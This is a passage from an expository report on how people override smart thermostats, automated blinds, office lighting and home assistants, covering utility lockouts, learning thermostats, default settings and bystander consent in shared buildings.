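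By a rough calculation, counting the Californian overrides in the Ontario way would bring the two figures much closer. If the 1.7 daily overrides fell evenly across 17 waking hours, a six-hour window would contain 0.6 on average. If they also occurred independently of one another, about 45% of days would have at least one override in that window, still nine times Ontario's 5%. The season, the milder changes and people's absence during working hours could plausibly account for the rest, though neither experiment was designed to separate these effects.

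The 5% figure also includes the comparison group and the period before the new feature existed, so it measures how often ecobee owners in Ontario overrode their thermostats in general, not how often they rejected this feature. The 88% cut in compressor use is better evidence that overrides did not defeat the feature, because it already takes them into account. When people did override the feature, they almost completely cancelled its effect on the setpoint.

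The two energy results can both be right. Giving people a programmable device may save no energy on average if they use it to make themselves more comfortable, but adding a specific, modest automation to a device they already know may still cut their use at peak times. The second experiment is more useful for designing an override, because people could easily override the automation on any afternoon and it still had most of its effect.

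### When the company can disable the override

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit, Xcel Energy raised the thermostats of customers in its Colorado AC Rewards programme and did not let them change the setting back. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the lockout affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F. He said they could normally override such messages.

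Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. A thermostat set to 79°F should run the air conditioner in a room that hot, so those homes presumably had a higher setting or an air conditioner that could not keep up. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. A company vice-president said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override their thermostats.

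Talarico noticed the heat, learned the cause from the message, and found and tried the control, but the setting would not change. Only this last step of the correction chain failed, so a clearer explanation on the screen would not have cooled the room.

Xcel had disclosed the possibility in some places. 9NEWS, another Denver television station, reported that the company's website described rare system emergencies in which customers could not opt out. When South Dakota's utility regulator asked whether all customers could opt out at the same time, Xcel replied in Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that it could call mandatory events if the regional grid operator required them. But on an enrolment page for thermostat owners, Xcel Energy tells customers that they stay in complete control and can opt out of any event at any time, without mentioning an exception. Talarico said he had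 no idea that the company could lock him out, which raises a question about how Xcel enrolled its customers as well as about the control.

The best argument for a lock, raised by the South Dakota regulator's question, is that a utility close to a blackout needs to know how much demand it can remove. The hottest afternoons are when most people want to leave the programme. If the power fails, nobody has air conditioning, including people who never enrolled.

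The logs allow a rough estimate of how much the lock mattered. About 2,800 of the 22,000 customers would have left the event at Sarran and colleagues' override rate, and about 7,700 at a rate of 35%. In either case, most would have stayed without being forced to. But if overrides would have halved the savings, as Craig and colleagues estimate for Southern California, the lock doubled the savings from the event. On a day hot enough to cause an emergency, the effect of overrides would probably be closer to Craig and colleagues' estimate.

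Even so, the event showed that turning the dial was a request to a remote company, though for six years it had looked like direct control over the thermostat. The company had granted every request until the grid was in trouble. To see which overrides the thermostat can carry out by itself, a designer or evaluator would have to test the dial during a simulated emergency and again with the internet connection down, because a test on an ordinary day would not reveal this dependence.

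The problem may soon extend beyond air conditioning. *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* (Gearino, 2026) describes an Illinois programme that uses networks of home appliances to relieve the grid. *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reports that a company that pools thermostats has launched a similar service for the whole home. Each added appliance needs its own rule for who can stop it, because an hour without a tumble dryer matters less than an hour without cooling.

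Locks also affect people unequally. In August 2026, a Colorado woman posted a video saying her thermostat had told her she was not allowed to lower its setpoint while the grid was under stress. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) could not verify the circumstances. She suggested making it easier for households with babies or elderly people to opt out, which is reasonable whatever happened in her case.

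A utility that insists on a lock could reduce the harm by exempting such households in advance and capping how long the lock lasts. It could also have the thermostat release the lock when the room passes a fixed temperature, say 82°F. The thermostat already measures the room's temperature, so it wouldn't need a command from a server. The utility would get a smaller cut in demand from the hottest homes, but a wrong decision is most dangerous there.

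## Providing control in offices and other shared buildings

Many office workers can never adjust their thermostats, whereas Xcel's customers lost that control for one afternoon. An employer or landlord chooses the system, a facilities manager controls the settings, and the switch on the wall may control six desks or nothing. Most people in such a building are bystanders to the system, however long they have worked there.

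Sharing a control also changes the decision to override. An office worker usually has no reward to lose, but does have colleagues. In the inequality for households, the lost reward therefore gives way to *s*, what the person would pay to avoid annoying those colleagues. With hourly discomfort *d*, duration *t* and effort *e* as before, overriding is worthwhile when

d × t > e + s

Suppose the sun will be in someone's eyes for two hours, and they would pay $1 an hour to stop it. In a private office, they lower the blind at once, because they would pay only 10 cents to avoid the effort. In a shared office, where lowering the blind would darken five other desks, they squint until the sun moves if asking five people feels worse than losing $2.

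Using a control often takes more effort too. Reinhart (2004) built *Lightswitch-2002*, a computer model of how people use lights and blinds in offices with one or two occupants. He notes that people are less likely to interrupt their work to use a switch near the entrance than a control within easy reach. He also warns that the model does not readily transfer to open-plan offices, where people have no sense of controlling their surroundings.

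### Automatic blinds that people switch off

*Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) reports a five-month field study of automatic blinds in 40 Dutch offices. The motorised exterior venetian blinds moved automatically, but people could override them or switch the automatic mode off. The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, or 0.86 per office per day, and users started 73.6% of them. In most of the offices, people had switched the automatic mode off permanently.

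The 73.6% includes adjustments made while the automatic mode was off, when users had to start every one, whether or not they were correcting anything. It is therefore a poor measure of how often people reversed a movement the system had made. The number of offices that stopped using the automation is the stronger result.

The researchers sorted the users into four profiles. A companion paper, *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, 2014), describes one group that used the automatic mode and three that worked the blinds by hand. Manual use varied widely in the earlier field studies that Reinhart reviewed, where some people raised their blinds every day and others left them untouched for weeks or months.

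The companion paper also simulated the energy the building would need for heating and cooling with each group's pattern of use. The automatic group averaged 871 watts and the manual groups 2,573, about three times as much. Switching off the automation may therefore have added a lot to the building's energy bill, which the person who did it probably never saw.

People in manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than people in automatic mode, but this may be because those with the worst glare had the most reason to switch off automatic mode. Weather only partly predicted what people wanted. Hours of sunshine accounted for about 13% of the variation in users lowering their blinds (a correlation of 0.354).

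### Where the 88% figure comes from

Papers on automated façades often state that people override up to 88% of automatic blind movements. For example, Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues (2023) mention overrides "as high as 88 %" in *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades*. The figure comes from *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds* by Reinhart and Voss (2003), who monitored ten German offices from March to December 2000. The private and two-person offices had ordinary light switches and automatic exterior blinds that people could override.

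"As high as 88%" implies a maximum rather than an average. Reinhart and Voss found that people accepted automatic opening of blinds more readily than automatic closing, so the 88% most likely describes closing. If people reversed 88 of 100 closings but only 10 of 100 openings (the 10 is invented), the overall rate would be 49%. The 88% is also a share of blind movements in ten offices, so it doesn't mean that 88% of office workers reject automatic blinds.

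All the people in those offices used their blinds to keep out direct sunlight above 50 watts per square metre, so they did not object to lowered blinds as such. A system that closed the blinds only when direct sun reached the desk, and opened them again soon afterwards, would probably meet less resistance.

Luna-Navarro and colleagues tested a similar system in an open-plan office in northern Italy in late 2020. Eleven of the 14 people who worked there took part. The blinds stayed down throughout, but the slats tilted to block strong sun and returned to horizontal when it had passed. Anyone could override them from a touchscreen near the desks, and each override paused the automation for 30 minutes. After 17 days, the researchers turned the automation off for another 17 days, then turned it back on.

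People were more satisfied with the automation than with manual control, especially with the temperature, even though they reported more discomfort from a lack of daylight and view. In both conditions, they adjusted the blinds only two or three times a day. The group was small, the winter sun was weak, and a pandemic rota kept some people at home each week. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that office workers always prefer manual control. The half-hour pause may also have helped, because no one ended the automation for good after one annoying movement.

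### What happens when someone lowers the default

When people seldom touch a control, whoever chooses its default setting decides much of the outcome. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a randomised experiment at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They changed the default settings of office thermostats during one winter and observed for six weeks which settings people chose.

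Lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average, so people undid roughly 60% of the change. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of the effect, or about 0.25°C, to the occupants' behaviour. People who had adjusted their thermostats more often before the experiment were less influenced by the default.

A cut of 1°C also reduced the chosen settings more than a cut of 2°C. This may be because walking to the thermostat takes the same effort however cold the room is. Many people will put up with a room one degree cooler, but if it is two degrees cooler they get up and set the temperature they like. A facilities manager who wants to save energy may therefore save more with the smaller cut.

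An earlier working paper with the same title, *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, also reports no sign that the pattern differed between single offices and those with several occupants. This counts somewhat against the idea that colleagues inhibit one another. But two or three people in a room can easily agree on a setting by talking, which is harder for thirty.

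Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, tested default thermostat settings in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware. The heating in each room came on below 72°F and the cooling above 75°F, and the room's thermostat could shift both limits by up to 3°F either way. For four weeks in autumn 2024, staff remotely reset the thermostats in four groups of rooms, with a fifth group as a control, and didn't tell residents until afterwards. They turned the thermostats in two groups straight to the coolest position and moved those in the other two there in steps. Within each pair, they reset one group twice a week and the other every weekday at about six in the morning.

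In the fourth week, when all four groups had the coolest default, between 78% and 86% of the rooms in each group stayed at that setting the whole time. Some residents may have been content with a cooler room, since students in the control group turned their own thermostats down by an average of 1.7°F.

Others stayed at the default because they did not think they could change it. Of the 235 students who completed a survey, 24% had not known how to adjust their own room and 72% had not known how to adjust the communal rooms, although both kinds of thermostat worked the same way. About 27% believed their thermostat was faulty, and another 37% had used it but could not tell whether it worked. Staff checked every student room and found no evidence of a broken thermostat. One student in an earlier pilot tried the thermostat once, saw no result and never touched it again.

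The gap between the heating and cooling limits may explain some of this. At the coolest setting, the heating starts only below 69°F. A student in a room at 71.5°F, about the average in those groups, could turn the thermostat up by two degrees and raise that limit to 71°F, but the heating would stay off because the room was still warmer than that. The thermostat would be working as designed, but the student would have good reason to think it was broken. Even if a change did have an effect, the thermostat might be back at its original setting the next morning.

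Two thirds of the students said that other people's comfort influenced how they used the thermostat in their room. One wrote of the communal rooms, "It's not my space alone so I should not have control over it." People may therefore leave a default unchanged because they are content, because changing it takes effort, out of courtesy, or because of a mistaken belief. Nelson-Poteet leaves open whether the defaults made residents better or worse off. Students did object when conditions were bad enough, and the researchers abandoned a warm-weather pilot after a week because so many complained.

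### Thermostats that seem to do nothing

Office workers have similar doubts about their thermostats. *Usability and comfort in Canadian offices* (Ouf, Tamas and O'Brien, 2019) reports interviews with 170 people in 23 buildings on a Canadian university campus, held in their own offices in summer 2018. Many said that adjusting the thermostat had no effect on the temperature. On a five-point scale, interviewees rated their ability to adjust the thermostat 1.7 on average, the lowest score for any control. Thermal comfort scored 2.8, the lowest of any aspect of comfort.

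When asked whether their lighting, heating, cooling and ventilation were too manual or too automated, 88% of respondents answered somewhat or too automated. The same share wanted more manual controls, and nobody wanted more automation. These results are separate from the 88% for blinds. Most respondents (93%) disagreed that they had too many control devices on their walls.

These answers are strong evidence of frustration on one campus, but they don't show what a designer should make manual, because the question put four services on a single scale. Someone who wants to dim their own lights may be happy never to think about ventilation. *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façades* (de la Barra Luegmayer, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, includes a survey of office workers in Spain and the Netherlands that separated the services. People wanted different levels of automation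 for different services and times of day, and generally leaned towards a mix of automatic and manual control.

Ouf and colleagues also found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between comfort and perceived control. More control may make people more comfortable, but a well-built office may also provide both comfort and control.

### Where to put the control and what it should show

*Interface design for lighting and shading controls* (de la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the Delft experiments, in which 20 people tried six ways of controlling the lights and a motorised shade in a small office laboratory. Three set-ups used ordinary switches, placed by the door, on the desk, or split between the door and the window. The other three used a tablet on the desk. One version of the tablet display gave no extra information, another showed the current state of the lights and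 shade, and the third showed the current state plus a message when the person had completed the task.

Each time, the participant set the lights to 50% and the shade halfway, then sat down to work at a computer. The system automatically changed both settings, and the participant had to restore them. This is close to how people would correct an ambient system's decisions in practice, although a person who knows the task is to restore the settings does not need to notice the change first.

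People found controls on the desk easier to reach than those on the wall. Showing the current state improved the ratings, but the completion message made no meaningful difference. How easily people could reach and use the control predicted their overall satisfaction better than the information it gave them. Before the test, participants expected to want simple switches, but some changed their minds after using the tablet. The experiment did not include a wall-mounted tablet, so it cannot show whether the tablet would keep its advantage there.

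Where participants wanted the control depended on whether the office was shared. In an office of their own, 56% wanted it on the desk, but in a shared office the wall was the most popular position, at 44%. Only 39% chose the same position for both. These percentages are rough because the participants were imagining the shared office and were all between 23 and 40 years old.

A panel on the wall gives everyone access and lets them see who is changing what, but that visibility may deter a shy person from using it. De la Barra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided wall controls in shared offices to prevent conflict. A control on each desk takes less effort and less nerve to use, but then the lights change without other people knowing why. One possible compromise is to put controls on the desks and a small display on the wall that shows the current setting and when it will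 end, without naming the person who chose it.

Another Delft experiment varied the speed and direction of tint changes in smart glass. From the experiments as a whole, de la Barra Luegmayer concludes that people override automation more often when it is disruptive, and trust systems they find predictable and easy to control. But people may not notice slower changes, so slower is not always better.

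### Rules for sharing a control

Giving each person a separate zone avoids most disputes, because an override affects only the person who makes it. This works well with a desk lamp or a small fan but is harder with ceiling lights. Lashina (2022) points out in *Shared control in office lighting systems* that the grid of lights in an open-plan office does not line up with the desks, so the practical zone is a group of lights above a cluster of people.

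Lashina tested shared control of such groups in two field studies lasting three and a half and five months. People were more satisfied with the lighting when they shared control than when they had none, and they reported very little conflict. Conflict was low partly because people were conscious of others in the room and took steps to avoid disputes, so some of them presumably put up with light they didn't like. Lashina did the research at Philips, a lighting company with a commercial interest in the results.

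She also found that people minded losing control more than they had enjoyed getting it. An employer that offers controls as a trial and then removes them may leave people less happy than if it had never offered them.

A time limit on overrides stops one person's choice from applying to everyone indefinitely, and it restores the automation without anyone having to remember to do so. But the right limit is hard to choose. If the sun triggers a blind for four hours and each override lasts 30 minutes, as in the Italian office, someone who wants the view may have to override it eight times. TapHome's *Reset blinds back to automatic mode*, part of a manufacturer's manual, describes an office where a manual setting can last up to 24 hours but every blind returns to automatic at midnight, so one override covers the working day.

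Resetting overrides overnight suits blinds better than lights. In Lashina's second study, when the system remembered the last light level people had chosen instead of returning to its default each night, they made fewer adjustments and the lighting matched their preferences better. Someone who likes a dim desk on Monday will probably like it on Tuesday, but the glare that made them lower the blinds may be gone by then. The time limit on an override should therefore depend on whether the reason for it is likely to last.

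Voting lets quiet people influence a shared setting without confronting anyone. None of the experiments above tested it, but averaging the votes would reward exaggeration. Suppose five people under the same lights want 300, 350, 400, 500 and 700 lux. The average is 450, but the person who wants 300 can lower it to 390 by voting for zero. If the system uses the middle vote instead, it sets 400 whether that person votes for 300 or zero. However, the person who wants 700 would get too little light every day, and may have poor eyesight. Voting is a reasonable way to choose a default, provided that people who are outvoted have a lamp or can move desks.

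People need a named person to call about faults they can't fix with the controls in the room. Without one, they may not report the problem. In a new building at Carleton University in Ottawa, lights in private offices came on whenever a sensor detected someone, even in bright daylight. Gilani and O'Brien (2018), in *Impact of lighting control schemes on occupant satisfaction and energy*, found that many occupants disliked this and dealt with it themselves without contacting the facilities department.

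Five years after the building opened, the researchers began monitoring 25 of the offices. They later changed a few small switches inside each light control, which took about five minutes per office. After that, people had to turn the lights on themselves, and the lights went off after 30 minutes without movement. Lighting energy use fell by an average of 62%, and most people were more satisfied. Two people preferred the old arrangement because they often arrived with their hands full.

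A name and telephone number on the light switch might have alerted someone to the problem years earlier. It would have helped only if that person had the authority to change the setting and told people what they had done. A caller who hears nothing back concludes, like the student with the apparently broken thermostat, that trying to change the setting is pointless.

### Signs that the controls have failed

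People often improvise when the official controls don't work for them. Ouf and colleagues found that two people had covered their air vents with cheesecloth to catch dust. Others had removed bulbs because they could not dim the lights, and one had covered a fluorescent lamp with paper, creating a fire hazard. In another office, a desk and window sill blocked access to the blind cord.

These are overrides, but no building log records them. Covering a sensor is worse, because it also gives the system false information. A motion sensor covered with tape reports that the room is empty. If that sensor also controls the heating for eight people, someone who tapes over it to stop an annoying light may leave the other seven cold.

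| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode off in most rooms | It acts at the wrong times, or people have no milder way to object | Which movement came just before people switched it off |
| Tape over a sensor | People cannot stop the action it triggers | What else depends on the sensor |
| Missing bulbs or covered lamps | The light is too bright and has no dimmer | Whether people can dim or switch off single lamps |
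| Private heaters and fans | The thermostat is weak, slow or shared | How long the room takes to respond |
| A thermostat nobody touches | Contentment, courtesy, or a belief that it is broken | Whether people know how to use it and think it works |

The last sign is the easiest to overlook because it looks like success. Facilities staff can investigate it in an afternoon by asking people in a few rooms to raise the temperature by two degrees, then watching whether they know how and timing how long the heating takes to start.

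## Deciding what the system learns from an override

Remembering people's last choice worked well for Lashina's office lights, but people's needs at home vary more from day to day. Someone may turn the heating down because of a fever, a party or a visitor, and that setting may be wrong a few days later.

A learning system such as a thermostat can treat an override as a correction for today, as a lasting new preference, or as noise to discard, such as a child playing with the dial. The person turns the dial the same way each time and usually can't tell how the software has treated it. McAreavey and colleagues, who built their own system for learning from overrides for a field study, report that the methods used in commercial thermostats are trade secrets.

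A thermostat that mistakes a one-time correction for a lasting preference repeats the wrong temperature every day. If it makes the opposite mistake, the person has to turn the dial again every day.

### Nineteen homes with the first Nest

Yang and Newman saw both mistakes in their study of the first Nest thermostat. Between February and September 2012, they interviewed 23 people in 19 households across eight American states, nearly always by phone. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. They uploaded weekly screenshots of the schedule and of the hours the heating or cooling had run. Eight of the ten had owned the thermostat for less than three weeks when they started, so the diaries mostly record first impressions.

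Most participants liked the Nest, largely for its looks and the phone app. Nine said its learning feature remembered their settings well enough, but eight said the feature did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, so the learning seems to have worked best in homes where a fixed schedule would also have worked.

One man was satisfied with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. The family had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather and had come to stay. The thermostat then learned the cooler setting as a daily habit. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. In the correction chain, the override held, but for longer than anyone wanted. Another participant had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant" because it would not stay at the 75°F chosen for the evening.

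A software developer was working at home one afternoon when the room reached about 80°F because his Nest thermostat had switched to its setting for an empty house. He set it back to 73°F and turned off the feature that detects whether anyone is home. For the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour so that it would register him, since he wasn't sure that turning the feature off had worked. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out, and he regretted turning the feature off. He left it off anyway because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

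A third man played with the dial for a week because it was fun, and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it, started again and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Later he deleted the temporary changes the Nest had stored, and the Nest stopped updating the schedule. After nine months, he had entered everything on the schedule by hand. He didn't know why the learning had stopped and thought it was probably his own fault.

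Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* suggests one possible reason. The learning feature on older Nests does not change any temperature that a person has entered or edited in the schedule. After the initial period, it also ignores a change at the dial unless someone repeats it on another day. A schedule entered by hand would therefore hardly change. This is a guess, because the instructions may describe later software and Yang and Newman did not establish the cause. If it is right, he had stopped the thermostat from learning without realising it.

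Another question is whose overrides the system should learn from. One father set his Nest thermostat's schedule by hand so that it wouldn't learn from his family. He thought they set the temperature needlessly high or low, though they presumably found those settings comfortable.

The sample was narrow. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology. The Nest cost $249, when a programmable thermostat cost $30–40. Yang and Newman tried to recruit more women who had bought a Nest or were in charge of one, but had difficulty finding them. In 15 of the households they interviewed only the main user, so the study contains little about bystanders. Yang and Newman also warn against applying the findings directly to lighting, security or entertainment. Still, if software developers could not work out what their thermostat was learning, less technical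 owners probably did no better.

The product was also a first version. It learned preferences only from changes at the controls, and people had no convenient way to tell it which changes to forget. Yang and Newman argue that more sensors and better models would not have removed the underlying difficulty, and a small calculation supports their argument.

### A five-day visit

Suppose a thermostat moves its setting 30% of the way towards each day's input:

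new setting = old setting + 0.3 × (input − old setting)

A household normally likes 21°C. A guest stays for five days, and someone sets the thermostat to 18°C each day. After she leaves, someone sets it to 21°C each day.

| Day | Input | Learned setting at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | – | 21.0°C |
| 1 | 18°C | 20.1°C |
| 3 | 18°C | 19.0°C |
| 5 | 18°C | 18.5°C |
| 6 | 21°C | 19.3°C |
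| 8 | 21°C | 20.1°C |
| 10 | 21°C | 20.6°C |

The visit pulls the setting down to about 18.5°C. Somebody in the household then has to turn the dial to 21°C on five separate days to bring the setting back within half a degree. If people put on jumpers instead, the thermostat gets no input and stays at 18.5°C.

Slower learning doesn't help much. At 10% a day, the setting falls only to about 19.8°C during the visit, but takes nine days of inputs to return to within half a degree of its original value. If the household's taste really changed to 18°C, the slower thermostat would take about 17 days to get within half a degree of the new temperature, compared with about five for the faster one.

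Changing the learning rate can't make the system treat a guest's five-day visit differently from a new resident's first five days, because both produce the same inputs. If someone marks the visit as an exception, the guest still gets 18°C and the learned setting stays at 21°C, so nobody has to change it back afterwards.

Overrides are also a biased sample of what people want. People adjust a thermostat when they are uncomfortable, and rarely think of it when they are out. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), point out that a thermostat that learns only from these adjustments could favour comfort over saving energy, even in a household that bought it to save energy. They propose a thermostat that saves energy by default and makes suggestions, but still lets people choose comfort within limits. That would reduce the bias, but someone still has to set the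 limits, and a household might reasonably object to a company doing it.

### Yang and Newman's three proposals

With *exception flagging*, the system learns from ordinary use, but people can mark an input it should not learn from. They only have to do this when something unusual happens. Yang and Newman noted that people may not realise at the time that they are doing something exceptional. They thought exceptions might be easier to recognise in retrospect, but were unsure how or when to ask about them.

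One promising time to ask the person is when the inputs change back. In the example, someone sets 21°C on the sixth day, after five days at 18°C. The thermostat could then offer to restore the schedule from before the visit, and one tap would replace four more days of corrections. By then the person knows the visit is over and doesn't have to predict anything.

The Nest thermostat, which inspired flagging, does not seem to have adopted it. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes ways to accept, reject, switch off or erase what the thermostat has learned, but no way to mark a single adjustment as an exception.

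The second proposal is what Yang and Newman call "incidental intelligibility". The system would explain its learning in small pieces while people do something else, such as changing the temperature. Explanations on request help people who want to investigate, but Nest owners seldom wanted to until something went wrong.

The computer scientist Michael Mozer had reached a related view after running adaptive systems in his own home for several months. Yang and Newman report that he concluded in 2005 that such a house has to teach its occupants how it works, or they won't know what to do when part or all of it fails. The advice is more striking because Mozer had built the system himself, though one researcher's house is a very small sample.

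Google has adopted something close to this proposal. When someone changes the temperature on a fourth-generation Nest, they see a message that the thermostat is learning from the change. They may later see messages that it has updated a preset temperature, or moved or added a scheduled event. Horne (2026), in *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances*, describes a similar feature for written rules. Since July, the Google Home app has warned people who try to save an automation that has conditions but no event to start it.

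A person who is told only that the system is learning doesn't know what it will learn. A message such as "Second evening at 18°C. One more and this becomes your usual setting" would explain both the consequence and how to avoid it. Skrebe and Stumpf used a similar message about money in one of their imagined situations. It warned that raising the temperature three times in a month during periods of high demand would forfeit a £5 rebate, and stated how many times the person had already done so.

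*Constrained engagement*, the third proposal, means designing for occasional but thoughtful input. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had got this mostly right, because its pleasant controls drew people into managing their heating. Skrebe and Stumpf explicitly aimed for it in their heating study. ThermoCoach, the schedule recommender that Yang and colleagues tested, also fits. It kept a household's usual temperatures, added energy-saving periods when the house tended to be empty, and let people account for things the sensors had missed, such as a pet at home.

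Other researchers have asked whether people would like to teach their homes directly. *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents* (2022) explored letting residents help train the software, partly so they would feel more in control of it. Yang and Newman doubted that people would put up with a special training mode for a thermostat. Both could be right, since someone may enjoy teaching the system for an afternoon but not want to do it every month.

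### Expiry, questions, lists and undo

Designers have several ways to limit the damage when a system learns the wrong thing from an override. The table compares how four of them would handle the guest's visit and a real change of taste.

| Design | After a five-day visit | After a lasting change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides expire and teach nothing | The old setting returns by itself | Someone overrides every day or edits the schedule | People get tired of repeating themselves |
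| One question after a repeated override | Someone answers "just for now" | Someone answers "from now on" | Nobody answers |
| A visible list of what the system has learned | Someone deletes the entry | Nobody has to act | Nobody opens the list |
| Undo | Someone restores the earlier schedule | Nobody has to act | It also removes lessons worth keeping |

Letting overrides expire is the safest choice for homes with many visitors, but it gives up most of the benefit of learning. Asking the user keeps that benefit if the system asks at the right time. For example, a household might have six two-day visits and two five-day visits a year, each with its own temperature, and one lasting change. A thermostat that asked on the first day of each would ask nine questions, eight of them about visits, while one that waited until the third day in a row would ask three.

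A thermostat that learned automatically on the third day would be wrong in two of those three cases. Older Nests require a repeat on a second day, which filters out one-off accidents but could still store all eight visits. The numbers are invented, but most households probably have more short disruptions than permanent changes, which favours asking over learning automatically.

If nobody answers the question, the thermostat should treat the change as temporary. The household may then have to repeat an override, but they will notice that, whereas a wrongly learned setting can go unnoticed for weeks.

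Google's current thermostat offers a version of this choice. In Automatic mode, it changes the schedule and sends a notification. In Suggestions mode, it lets the user accept or reject each change before it takes effect. The suggestion goes to someone with the Google Home app, who is probably the right person to decide in this case, because the householder usually knows when the guest is leaving.

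A list works better if it shows where each entry came from. An owner in the study by Yang and colleagues could see that he had set 75°F himself on a Wednesday afternoon, and that the learning feature had copied it to the other four weekdays. He could therefore tell which entries he had chosen and which the software had generalised. Few owners will look this closely for long, as the same researchers found when they returned a year or more later, so a list is more useful for investigating a problem someone has already noticed than for discovering one.

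It should also be clear what deleting a schedule entry does. It could remove this temperature, stop the system from learning it again, or stop the system from learning anything at that hour. The man whose Nest stopped learning after he tidied his schedule could not tell which of these he had chosen.

Ideally, undo should remove only what the system learned by mistake. Google's thermostat reset erases all the learned temperature preferences and cannot be undone, and clearing the weekly schedule has the same effect. To remove what the thermostat learned during a guest's five-day visit, a household would have to erase months of useful learning as well. Saving a copy of the schedule each week would let people restore last Sunday's version instead. The copies would take little storage, but they would also record the family's routine.

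### What home assistants remember

People who talk to a language-model assistant can explain an override when they request it. "Keep it at 18 until Sunday, my daughter's visiting" indicates that the change is an exception and when it ends. The thermostat can use both facts only if the assistant passes them on. If the assistant sends only "18°C", the thermostat receives the same input as it would without the explanation.

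*Gemini for Home context memory expands to 15 mins* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that Google expanded the assistant's memory in July 2026 so that it keeps the context of a conversation for 15 minutes. Someone can ask for the kitchen lights, come back a few minutes later and say "dim it to 50%" without naming the lights again. This makes an immediate correction easier, but the assistant will no longer have that context the next evening. For a lasting change, the household would need to edit an automation or rely on some other stored preference.

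The short window prevents a passing remark from affecting the house for months. A lasting memory would save people from repeating themselves but would bring back the guest problem. Yu and colleagues' experimental agent, IoTGPT, stores a user's corrections for next time. Suppose a similar assistant receives the request about the daughter and saves the note "prefers 18°C". The note omits the person, the reason and the end date, so the model may apply it to every later request about heating.

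One advantage of notes in ordinary language over the 30% learner's single number is that people can read them. A householder can check, correct or delete "18°C while Anna is staying, until Sunday 14 June" without understanding how the assistant works. The assistant could read the note back when it saves it, which takes a few seconds and lets the person catch a mistake while they still remember what they meant. To test such a memory, an evaluator could give the assistant a temporary instruction, wait until it expires, and then ask for "the usual temperature".

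## Getting consent in homes and shared buildings

A note such as "18°C while Anna is staying" helps a home assistant set the right temperature, but it also records where Anna will be that week. The householder dictated the note, and Anna may not know it exists.

Consent is valid if the person knows what they are agreeing to, can refuse without a serious penalty, and can withdraw later. All three conditions are hard to meet with a single agreement on the day of installation when the system keeps acting and learning for years.

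The information people relied on when they consented to a device can go out of date. *Stick-on Logitech sensor lets offices react to the people inside them* (White, 2026) describes a small office sensor that uses radar to detect whether a room is occupied. A recent update lets it send its readings to ten platforms that companies use to manage rooms and buildings. Staff who didn't mind the sensor before the update might well object to this wider sharing.

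Even if each update is very unlikely to add anything objectionable, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of updates. Suppose 5% of updates add a function that a particular resident would have refused. With an update every two weeks, the chance of at least one such function in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. If the share is 1%, the chance is about 23%.

A real choice is easiest for the buyer, who can decide not to buy the device, while everyone else has to refuse one that is already installed.

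A motion sensor can't ignore one person in a room and keep responding to the others, so when one of four residents withdraws consent, either all four lose the automation or the withdrawal has no effect. The schedule may also still reflect what the system learned from that person's habits.

### Who gets to refuse

| Person | What they usually know | What refusing may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | What the box and set-up screens say | The product |
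| Partner or other adult | What the buyer mentions | A quarrel |
| Child | What a parent explains | Often there is no way to refuse |
| Guest | What they can see from the sofa | An awkward conversation, or the visit |
| Domestic worker | What the employer discloses | The job |
| Tenant | What the landlord discloses | The flat |
| Employee | What a sign or an email says | Good relations with the employer, or the job |

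In a home with a couple, two children, a cleaner and 30 visitors a year, 35 people are exposed to the sensors, and typically only one of them has accepted the terms. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that major brands' English-language privacy policies rarely mention bystanders except in obscure disclaimers, which try to make the device owner responsible for them. The policies contain almost no guidance on how an owner could meet that responsibility.

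*Occupant Privacy Perception, Awareness, and Preferences in Smart Office Environments* (2022) notes that people in offices often consent only implicitly, by turning up to work.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports what domestic workers in the UK said about smart devices in their employers' homes and their own. Devices monitored them at work, but at home they managed the settings themselves, often to protect their families and visitors. One also took the neighbours' privacy into account. The workers had the same skills in both places, so the difference in control came from whose house it was.

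Most household administrators had only a limited understanding of how the devices handled data, and some devices became active unexpectedly even with listening features turned off. An administrator who consents for a family may therefore know little more than the rest of the family does.

### Who ends up with the controls

In many of those workers' own households, men configured the devices and decided who could use them, while women were "passenger users". One participant said a man in her household thought he should control the cameras because he saw himself as head of the family. Another described a home that relied on mutual trust and explicit consent. Interviews like these can't show how common each pattern is.

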